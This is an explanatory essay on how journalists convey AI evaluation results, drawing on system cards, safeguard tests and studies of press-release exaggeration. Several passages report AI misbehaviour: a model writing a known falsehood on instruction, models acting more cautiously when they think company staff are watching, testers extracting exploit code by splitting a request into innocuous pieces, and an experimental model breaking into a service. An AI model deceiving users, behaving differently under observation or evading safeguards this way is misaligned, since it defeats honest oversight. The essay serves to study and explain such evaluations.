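# How Tech Journalism Shapes Public and Policymaker Understanding of AI Evaluations

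## What an AI evaluation is and how its results reach the news

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence system. It may measure what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. AI companies run evaluations before they release a new model, some governments run their own, and a small profession of outside testers has also developed. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review advised by experts from more than 30 countries.

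Most people never read the testers' own write-ups, which are long and technical. Voters and legislators usually learn the results from a news story, often one that an outlet has rewritten from another outlet's. How well the public understands a test therefore depends a good deal on journalists, and on what the testers could fairly claim.

### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluations fall roughly into benchmarks, capability tests, behaviour tests and safeguard tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the American AI company Anthropic, includes examples of all four. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

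A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions on 41 topics, which the model must answer without looking anything up. The scorer subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts "I don't know" as zero. Mythos 5.1 got a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 (the gap was within the margin of error) and above every other Claude model. It declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A reporter could truthfully write that the new model knows more, or that it makes more mistakes. A benchmark shows how models compare on its questions under its scoring rule, but it doesn't measure how often a model will mislead a nurse or a tax adviser. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has described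 automated question sets as "broad but shallow" tools that can show where to investigate further.

A capability test is designed to draw out a model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of capability from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Success is therefore strong evidence of a capability, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have set the task up badly or the model may not have been "trying".

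Anthropic's example concerns Firefox, the web browser. Testers gave the model crashes from 50 categories, which an earlier Claude model had found in version 147, and asked it to turn one into an exploit, a working attack. They ran five trials on each category, for a total of 250. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. But the test setting contained the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other layers of defence that surround it in the real product, and Firefox's developers had patched the flaws in the next version. The result supports the claim that the model can nearly always build an attack from a known crash against that stripped-down target, but it doesn't measure how often the model could break into the browser on somebody's laptop.

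In a behaviour test the question is what a model chooses to do in some situation, often one the testers invented. The simplest sort is RealityTest, which the AI Security Institute released in June 2026 to check whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks. Anthropic's card includes a subtler one, MASK, in which testers first elicit what the model believes and then press it to contradict itself. On its 904 prompts Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. When standing instructions steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was a fake, even though its own reasoning text identified the claim as false and the request as "low-harm". (MASK is also a fixed question set with a scoring rule. The categories overlap.)

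A behaviour test measures how often a model did something in the situations tested. Applying that result to ordinary use requires a further argument, which has become harder to make because models can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed it was talking to AI-company employees.

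Safeguards are the technical barriers that developers put in place to stop users from getting harmful help out of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how to test them separately from capabilities. In a safeguard test, the tester plays the attacker. Trajectory Labs, a company under contract to Anthropic, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get cyberattack code out of Fable 5.1. Its staff never obtained a working exploit from the model alone, but in four sessions they did get one by breaking the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model help with the dangerous part. Such a test can show only that particular testers, with the time and methods they had, did not get through. As Bengio and colleagues point out, finding no risk does not mean that the risk is low.

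Small changes in set-up can change any kind of evaluation result. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to a model without standing instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. With the standing instructions that the company uses on its chat site, 99.53% were. A news story could report either number as "how safe the model is".

### Who runs the tests, and where the results appear

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, so readers of the card have to take the company's word for much of what happened. Third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, exist partly to reduce that dependence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited use of the model, little information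 about it and not much time. It proposes labels for levels of access, from AL1, in which evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, to AL3, in which they can inspect the model's internals and have comprehensive information. Readers who knew that a clean result came from AL1 testing would weigh it differently. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

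Evaluators also sign paid contracts with the companies whose products they test. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. A reporter who asks a third-party evaluator for an outside view may therefore be asking somebody with a stake in the answer, and it's fair to tell readers so.

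Government institutes don't depend on a developer's fee, and the British one argues that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security expertise to a test. But when the British institute began its work, techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that it would publish only selected results and did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". News stories that treat a government test as a pass certificate therefore claim more than the testers do.

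Evaluation results appear in research papers, blog posts, government reports and company risk reports, such as Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (2026). For a new commercial model, the main source is usually the system card, a report the developer publishes alongside the model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. These cards can be very long. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through the cards for each release, admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at such length a reader has to "skip over various things".

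System cards are more candid than one might expect from documents that companies write about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its summary that the model helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate of the models tested and also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Some cards include outside work. The card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on METR's findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses under a separate heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Still, the company that sells the model decides what goes in. A reporter on deadline with 300 pages to read is likely to start with the summary or, more likely still, the announcement.

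### From the test to the reader

Typically, testers run an evaluation and write it up, and the company or institute announces the result. A journalist writes the first story, other outlets rewrite it, and editors and social media staff compress it into a headline and a post, which a policymaker may read before a committee hearing. Researchers who study health news have measured what gets lost in a similar process by comparing each story with its press release and the original paper. In AI news, the details usually lost are the test conditions, the uncertainty, the comparison group and the source.

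The conditions of a test are easily lost in reporting because there are so many of them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) sorts tests by whether the setting is live or sealed, how long and complex the tasks are, how many there are, whether people may help when the system gets stuck, and whether the testers study its actions closely or rely on a single score. Two tests of "hacking ability" can differ on all of these. If the testers' write-up is vague about scope, journalists cannot supply the missing detail. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting evaluations, treats a clear statement of scope as the protection against misreading.

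A launch announcement differs from an evaluation write-up because its purpose is to promote a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, open problems in black-hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and covers safety under a later heading. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic called the model state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. A news story that draws only on such an announcement therefore reflects the company's choice of what to feature.

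Rewriting distorts results further. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, a training company's digest of the June system card, tells readers that the model can "find and weaponize" software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts. The figure matches Mythos 5's 221 exploits out of 250 in the Firefox test, but "find" is wrong because the testers had supplied the crashes. "Software vulnerabilities" is also too broad, since the target was one browser's engine without its outer defences. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards restrict that kind of work.

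Headlines can leave out caveats that the article includes. After the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), two trade outlets put the good news in their headlines, with CIR Magazine running *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* and Computer Weekly running *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. CIR Magazine's article adds that every system the institute tested was still open to some form of bypass, so someone who read only the headline would come away too reassured. The same article can also run under headlines with very different tones. Khari Johnson's report on AI evaluators for CalMatters, a California newsroom, appeared on Lost Coast Outpost with a headline about AI "killing us all". Weeks later, a television station's website ran it as *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026).

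Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can break into a small office network. The testers give the model a valid employee password, switch off the alarms and run 20 trials. The model reaches the payroll file in 12 of them. Under the same conditions, a free attack script that has been on the internet for years reaches it in 11. With so few trials, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 39% and 78% (95% Wilson interval), so a lead of one trial is almost no evidence that the model is better than the script.

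| Link | Wording | What has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written report | With a valid password and no alarms, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (interval 39–78%); a free script succeeded in 11 | Nothing |
| Announcement | Our model broke into 12 of 20 simulated office networks, one more than a standard tool | The password and the alarms |
| First news story | The company said its AI broke into 60% of simulated office networks, beating a standard tool | The number of trials, and so the uncertainty |
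| Rewritten story | AI can break into most office networks, company says | The comparison, and the word "simulated" |
| Headline | AI can hack most offices | The company as source |
| Social post | AI can now hack your office | "Most" |
| Legislator | Why are we allowing a product that can break into any business in my district? | Any sign that there was a test |

No single editor in that sequence did anything outrageous. They could just as easily have understated the result, with headlines such as "AI hacker fails 40% of the time, even with the password" or "AI no better than an old script, tests show". Twenty trials can't establish that second claim either. A fair sentence, such as "Given a password and no alarms, the AI got into 12 of 20 test networks, about as many as a free tool", would fit in most news stories.

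### Judging a story

A few measures cover most of what can go right or wrong in coverage like this. The basic one is whether the story's claim is exactly as strong as the one in the testers' report. Another is whether the story keeps the caveats that change the meaning. In the invented example, it would need to mention the password but could omit the brand of the office printers. A third is whether the story uses independent sources, meaning people who neither built the model nor depend on its maker for money or access. The contracts described above make this harder than it sounds.

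The last is correcting stories when facts change, which can happen quickly. Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it the next day, removing a quotation that had come from a different model and updating the findings of an outside research group. A journalist who had used that quotation would have had to reopen the file to learn that the story needed a correction.

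A story can do well on all four and still mislead, because the test itself may be weak. The problem is often construct validity, or whether the test measures what it is supposed to. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found this to be a recurring complaint in about 100 studies. The judging may also be unreliable. In ExploitGym, another hacking test in Anthropic's card, the model under test also judges whether an attack used the intended flaw.

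In Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nonetheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the model was trying to sway simulated people. A reporter could copy the score and the threshold accurately and still leave readers believing that the model had shown it can manipulate real people.

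## How exaggeration passes from press releases into science news

In the invented office-network test, the company's announcement had already left out the password and the alarms before any journalist covered the test. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with real AI tests, but several teams have studied the problem in health research. They compared press releases with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed, and found that much of the exaggeration that seemed to come from journalists was already in the releases.

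### The 2014 study of UK universities

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about published studies with possible relevance to human health. It matched each release to the peer-reviewed paper and to any stories in the national press, excluding broadcast news. There were 668 such stories.

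They then graded the wording of all the documents on fixed scales. The four levels for advice were no advice, hints, recommendations to people such as doctors, and direct advice to the reader. They used a seven-level scale for causal claims, but only for studies that had observed a correlation. At the weak end was the claim that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, followed by "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase". The strongest claim was that wine increases cancer risk. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether the text presented the findings as being about humans.

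A release or story counted as exaggerated if its wording ranked higher on the scale than anything in the paper. For causal claims, the coders read the paper's abstract and discussion, and the title and first two sentences of the release and the story, because news puts its main point first. A second person repeated the coding for about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time. The researchers didn't judge whether the papers were right. They assumed that many already overstate their results, so the figures for exaggeration are probably too low.

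By this measure, 40% of the releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated the relevance of non-human research to people. News stories tended to match the releases. When a release was exaggerated, 58% of stories exaggerated the advice, 81% the causal claim and 86% the relevance to humans. When a release was no stronger than its paper, the figures were 17%, 18% and 10%.

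### What the 81% and the 18% amount to

News stories were about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate a causal claim when the press release did (81% versus 18%). The usual summary of this result is an odds ratio of about 20, which is easy to misread as "20 times as likely". The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of an exaggerated story were 81 to 19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, after a plain one. Dividing the first number by the second gives a little over 19, and the unrounded data give 19.7 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51.4).

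Judging how much blame belongs to journalists requires knowing what share of exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. For causal claims, that share was about 71% in the study by Sumner and colleagues. They list 92 stories about exaggerated releases, of which 81% (about 75) were exaggerated, and 169 about plain releases, of which 18% (about 30) were. In those 30, the exaggeration came from the newsroom or from some other source, such as a separate release from the journal.

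My 71% figure is a rough estimate. The 92 stories came from only 34 releases, and stories about the same release tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than 92 unrelated stories would. Sumner and colleagues corrected for this clustering by giving such stories less weight the more alike they are. My calculation ignores the clustering because it multiplies their corrected percentages back into raw counts. The confidence intervals are also wide, and at their extremes the share could be as low as 59% or as high as 85%.

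The 71% also doesn't show what would happen if universities stopped exaggerating. Some of the 75 stories would presumably have exaggerated anyway, since 18% of stories did so after plain releases. At that rate, about 17 of the 92 would have, which leaves 58 stories, or 55% of all the exaggerated ones, attributable to the releases. Even that assumes the releases caused the difference, which an observational study can't establish. Some papers may invite overstatement, so a press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate the same paper in the same way. A later randomised trial of corrected press releases addressed this problem directly.

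### Repeating the study

Researchers have since applied the method to other samples. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, coded 534 releases from the Lancet, the BMJ, Science, Nature and four other Nature titles. Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), coded 129 releases from Dutch universities and university hospitals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, coded 348 newer releases from the same 20 UK universities, this time with two people coding everything.

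For causal claims the four studies agree closely:

| Study | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after such a release | Stories that exaggerated after a plain release | Releases that got any coverage, exaggerated v plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumner and colleagues, UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% v 50% |
| Sumner and colleagues, journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 66% v 49% |
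| Schat and colleagues, Dutch universities, 2015 | 20% | 92% | 6% | 71% v 49% |
| Bratton and colleagues, UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 57% v 56% |

Leiden University's *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018) found the sharpest contrast, with news stories 16 times as likely to be exaggerated when the press release was. The comparable British figure is four and a half times, not the odds ratio of 20, because the Dutch figure is a ratio of probabilities. In one Dutch case, a paper had found less Parkinson's disease among men in creative jobs, but the release and the news stories claimed that creative work protects against the disease. When a newspaper's fact-checker asked, one of the researchers complained that the news had got her results wrong.

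Of the 40 exaggerated Dutch stories, 34 (85%) followed an exaggerated release, compared with only about 55% in the journal sample. Press offices exaggerated about equally often in both samples, so the gap comes mostly from stories about unexaggerated releases, of which 26% exaggerated in the journal sample and only 6% in the Dutch one. Press offices' share of the blame therefore depends both on how often releases exaggerate and on how often stories exaggerate when the release doesn't.

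The journal results suggest that scientists don't restrain their press officers. Journals exaggerated causal claims in their press releases less often than UK universities did in the same year, even though authors usually have less say over a journal's release than over their university's. Scientists normally approve university releases before they go out, and in a preliminary survey by the 2014 team, a surprising number admitted that their own releases had been exaggerated.

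Bratton and colleagues did not replicate the finding about advice. They found exaggerated advice in 49% of news stories when the press release exaggerated its advice and in 60% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect the definition of exaggerated advice is the problem. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist adds that readers shouldn't overindulge, the coding counts the warning as exaggeration because the paper contained no such advice. Writing for a different audience can also justify different wording.

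The animal research finding did hold. When a press release overstated the relevance to humans, 72% of news stories did too, compared with 9% when the release did not. But the share of university releases that exaggerated in this way had fallen from 36% to 21%. The proposed explanation is the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, in which UK institutions promised to mention animal work in their media releases. Some press officers had previously avoided mentioning animals so as not to draw attention to their laboratories. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody tested it directly.

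Another worry is that the causal scale separates "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase", which experiments show readers don't consistently distinguish. Some of the exaggeration that the coders counted would therefore have made no difference to readers. When researchers merged those levels and reanalysed the 2014 data, they counted less exaggeration, but exaggeration in press releases was still linked to exaggeration in news.

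### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

Press officers might exaggerate because they think it gets more news coverage. The UK studies found no reliable evidence that exaggerating causal claims does this. Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to get a story, though I would not make too much of the disagreement.

The Dutch result is based on 21 exaggerated releases, 15 of which got coverage, and its confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.04 only just excludes no effect. The UK intervals include an advantage of about 20 percentage points, which is roughly what the Dutch team saw. Exaggeration may help releases get coverage a little, but none of the samples was large enough to settle it.

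Bratton and colleagues describe a small experiment in which trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither had a detectable effect on their judgments. The trainees said they chose stories mostly for the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

News stories were more likely to include caveats when press releases did, but few releases had them. Sumner and colleagues found a caveat about the causal claim in only 14% of the university and journal releases combined. When the release had one, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Releases with such caveats got coverage slightly more often than the rest. The researchers warn that caveats might lose their effect if they became common.

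### Why releases carry so much weight

Journalists rely on press releases mostly because they are short of time. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, traced the sources of 2,207 domestic stories in five UK national newspapers over two weeks in 2006. Of these, 60% relied wholly or mainly on material from public relations (PR) departments, news agencies or other media. Newspapers had been adding pages for two decades without adding many journalists. Health stories depended most on PR, with 37% based wholly or mainly on it. The health editor of The Times told the researchers that his paper was "churning" out stories rather than writing them.

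A press release can also reach a newspaper through a news agency, without the reporter seeing the release. Among the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy, which suggests that an agency had rewritten the release and the newspaper had reused the agency's version. Most stories in the sample had a single main source, and the newspaper visibly tried to check the information or put it in context in only half of those stories.

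Those figures are 20 years old, but the pressure remains. *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage?* (Vogler and Schäfer, 2020) found signs that university PR had a growing influence on science news in Switzerland between 2003 and 2017, as universities expanded their PR departments and newsrooms lost resources. In Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 66% of journalists said they rely on PR material for story ideas. That number may well be too high, because Cision sells press-release distribution and recruited respondents through its own network. The survey reached 1,899 journalists, and 49% named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads as a major challenge, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Radio Ink's *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists’ Top Challenge* (2026).

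Press releases also supply quotations that reporters would otherwise have to collect themselves. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found at least one quote in 99.1% of UK releases and 84.5% of Dutch ones, most often from an author of the study. Only about 7% of the news stories quoted an independent expert.

Since these samples were collected, AI has given newsrooms another quick way to rewrite releases. More than 9% of articles in US newspapers contain some AI-written text, according to Maryland Today's *AI use in newspapers is widespread, uneven and rarely disclosed*. Chatbots can add exaggeration of their own. In a comparison described in Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, some were nearly five times as likely as human experts to overgeneralise when summarising research, though current models may do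 better.

### How far the health findings apply to AI

AI companies send their announcements to the same hurried newsrooms. In 2018, nearly 60% of UK articles about AI were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Reporters probably don't treat an AI company's launch post much more sceptically than a university's press release.

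The health researchers could compare a press release with a paper that outside reviewers had read and the press office hadn't written. AI announcements often lack such an independent baseline, because the developer designs the test, runs it, writes the system card and issues the announcement. Comparing the announcement with the card would show where the marketing team claimed more than the company's testers did. It would miss a badly designed test, or a card that oversold the result, because the two documents would agree. Few testers give readers much help in judging the reports themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that only four of the evaluation reports it examined disclosed whether they had gone through any peer review or quality assurance.

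Peer review wouldn't remove the problem either. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao et al., 2026) extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored how far each claim went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper, drawing partly on reviewers' comments. Two researchers with doctoral-level expertise then rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the automated ones (0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This method is more useful here than comparing two documents, because it checks a claim's wording against the results. A study of system cards would need to do the same.

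It would also need different scales. Most AI evaluations are experiments, so changing "associated with" to "causes" is not the typical mistake. The closest match in the health coding is generalising from mice to people, which resembles generalising from a simulated office to a real one. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) offers further categories, including changes in certainty and generalisation from particular cases. Both would apply to a story that turned "12 of 20 trials" into "AI can hack most offices".

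No published study appears to have applied coding of this kind to AI companies' announcements, the reports behind them and the resulting news. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype and argues that researchers share responsibility for it, but doesn't count cases. Software that detects exaggeration in press releases, such as the system in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), has so far been built for health science. Hand-coding would be slow, because the health teams spent three to four hours on each paper with its press release and news stories, and a system card can run to 300 pages.

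The closest thing to a measurement is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts audited state their conclusions about "AI" in general, not the particular models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. *Frontier Lag* doesn't claim that better models would have passed, but it describes how a test of one cheap model, with its reasoning mode off and no web search, could become the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The health studies looked only for exaggeration that made results sound more exciting, so a coder who used their scales unchanged could easily miss the exaggeration in that headline.

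## Who speaks in AI news, and how companies supply it

University press offices shape health news mainly through press releases. AI companies issue press releases too, but they also brief reporters early, offer executives for interviews, pay publishers for content and, in OpenAI's case, own a talk show. How much this matters depends partly on how often people from these companies appear in the coverage.

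### Whom reporters quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the main British count of sources in AI news, is eight years old. It covers eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. About a third of sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share for academics and six times the share for government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

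The one-third figure comes in two versions. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives 33% as the share of articles based on industry sources. A 2019 follow-up gives it as the share of unique sources that come from industry. The second version is probably right, since Nielsen used the same wording in his 2024 article for the Reuters Institute. The versions differ substantially, because nearly every article could contain an industry source even if only a third of all sources came from industry.

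The follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked at which academics get into the news. The researchers counted mentions of the 150 most-cited AI academics in each of the UK and the US in 114 news outlets between 1980 and September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the UK mentions, and another ten received 70% of the US mentions. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned. The researchers found no relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often reporters mentioned them. But the 16% of scholars with ties to a company received 64.8% of the mentions.

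The researchers' statistical model gives that advantage as 34.6 times as many mentions in the UK and 20.6 times in the US, but these estimates are very uncertain. Simple averages from the same data give about 8.5 and 11 times. The direction of cause is also unclear, because the big technology firms were hiring prominent academics, some of whom may have been in the news before the job offer. One journalist complained to the researchers that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had "bought up everybody".

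Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted sources in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the remaining third came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat also noted that the Times called company insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

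The 67% figure covers one newspaper over three months, so comparing it with the British 33% doesn't show that the share of company voices doubled. It also counts an executive praising a product the same as a spokesman answering an accusation. An article about a company's lawsuit will naturally quote the company.

*Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* ("Artificial intelligence in media discourse") is a 2025 German study by Grittmann, Brink and Kann. According to a summary by its publisher, the Otto Brenner Stiftung (*Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025), events and people from technology companies dominate the coverage, and articles that raise the social effects of AI treat them superficially. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of sources in English-language news for 2025 or 2026, so the share of company voices in stories about, say, a 2026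 system card is unknown.

### How a company's account reaches the newsroom

Besides publishing an announcement and a system card, a company may brief selected reporters under embargo before a launch, giving them the material early if they agree not to publish before a set time. An embargo can make stories more accurate, because reporters have more time to read the system card and call someone who understands it. But the company chooses which reporters get early access, and the outside experts they want to call often haven't seen the material. Once the embargo lifts, reporters who take more time to check their stories publish after their competitors.

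An exclusive gives a single outlet the news first. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) is a fairly ordinary example, though it concerns a donation, not a test. The story quotes two people, an OpenAI executive and the head of the organisation receiving the money. It mentions that newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but no outsider comments on the deal. An exclusive about a test result, reported this way, would include only the developer's interpretation.

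Interviews with senior staff are another regular source. In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Bode (2026) objects to stories that repeat an executive's claims without context or challenge. Such stories take little work to produce. One British technology journalist told the 2019 researchers that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day. Some interviewees in that study admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a single interview can supply quotes for many stories.

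Leaks and resignations give reporters information that the press office didn't choose to release, although a company can also leak on purpose. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four venture capitalists, released an episode about whether the warning was a "doomer psyop". One host complained that Coxon had offered no new evidence. It is equally reasonable to ask for new evidence in insiders' warnings and in companies' launch posts.

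Companies can also skip reporters. In spring 2026 OpenAI bought *TBPN*, a daily technology show, for more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces its own podcast. After OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a host on *TBPN* said that fear creates openings for commercial solutions.

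### When the launch comparison is uneven

Correct numbers can still mislead readers if the company chose an unfair comparison. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan worked through some historical examples in 2024, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks. Opus scored 50.45% on a test of graduate-level reasoning, against 35.7% for GPT-4, and 84.9% on a coding test, against 67%. The scores were much closer on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, where Opus scored 86.8% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

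Anthropic had taken the GPT-4 scores from OpenAI's launch post of March 2023. By the time Opus came out, OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-4 Turbo, which did better. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote to its report that some Microsoft researchers had obtained higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps through better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the team had tested GPT-4 Turbo, with no special prompting. Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo did in those tests on more than half of the benchmarks that had results for both models.

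Ars Technica's headline attributed the claim of "near-human" abilities to the company, but the announcement's uneven comparison would have made Opus's small lead look large to readers who relied on it. Chan didn't think the mistake was serious. He thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to use OpenAI's published numbers, and from his own use he judged Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 model then available.

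OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o had a similar problem. It compared the model's 88.7% on MMLU, achieved with step-by-step reasoning, to rivals' scores achieved without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption gave the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

In Chan's remaining example, by contrast, a reporter who took the company's summary at face value would have written a story that was too reassuring. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, dividing the work into five stages. Experts with the model did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate tests and made its threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, as researchers often do when they run many tests, since some will look positive by chance. It then reported no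 significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined effect was significant.

### General newsrooms, trade press and newsletters

To notice the dates in the Claude 3 announcement, a reader had to know that GPT-4 Turbo existed and have time to read the code. Few newsrooms have both the knowledge and the time. The table is a rough guide, and many outlets don't fit it.

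| | General newsroom | Trade press | Specialist newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Usually hours, for a reporter who may cover several subjects | Hours or days, often with many short items to file | As long as the writer likes |
| Expertise | Ranges from none to a full-time AI reporter | Knows the industry and its products, less reliably the statistics | Can be very high, but depends on one or two people |
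| Audience | Anybody, including legislators and their staff | People who buy, sell, secure or regulate the technology | Enthusiasts and insiders who tolerate length |
| Income | Subscriptions, advertising, licensing, grants | Advertising, events and courses, often sold to the industry covered | Subscriptions, sponsors, sometimes grants |

General newsrooms reach the most people and have the least time to spare. The 2019 researchers interviewed journalists at tabloids and online outlets who had to meet regular traffic targets, and their report describes how science and technology stories have gradually moved to reporters without specialist knowledge over a long period.

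Trade reporters know more, but they often work from announcements as well. The October 2026 coverage of a grant programme for AI journalism shows the difference one reporter's own research can make. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the funder as "close to the AI safety movement". The next day Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, introduced it as a nonprofit that supports journalism "helping society navigate advanced AI", which is close to the organisation's own mission statement. The trade site Media Copilot then ran Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, which an AI system drafted from Tani's scoop and a human edited. That article, which had an advertisement for the site's own AI course in the middle, kept the link to the safety movement and added that OpenAI also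 funds journalism.

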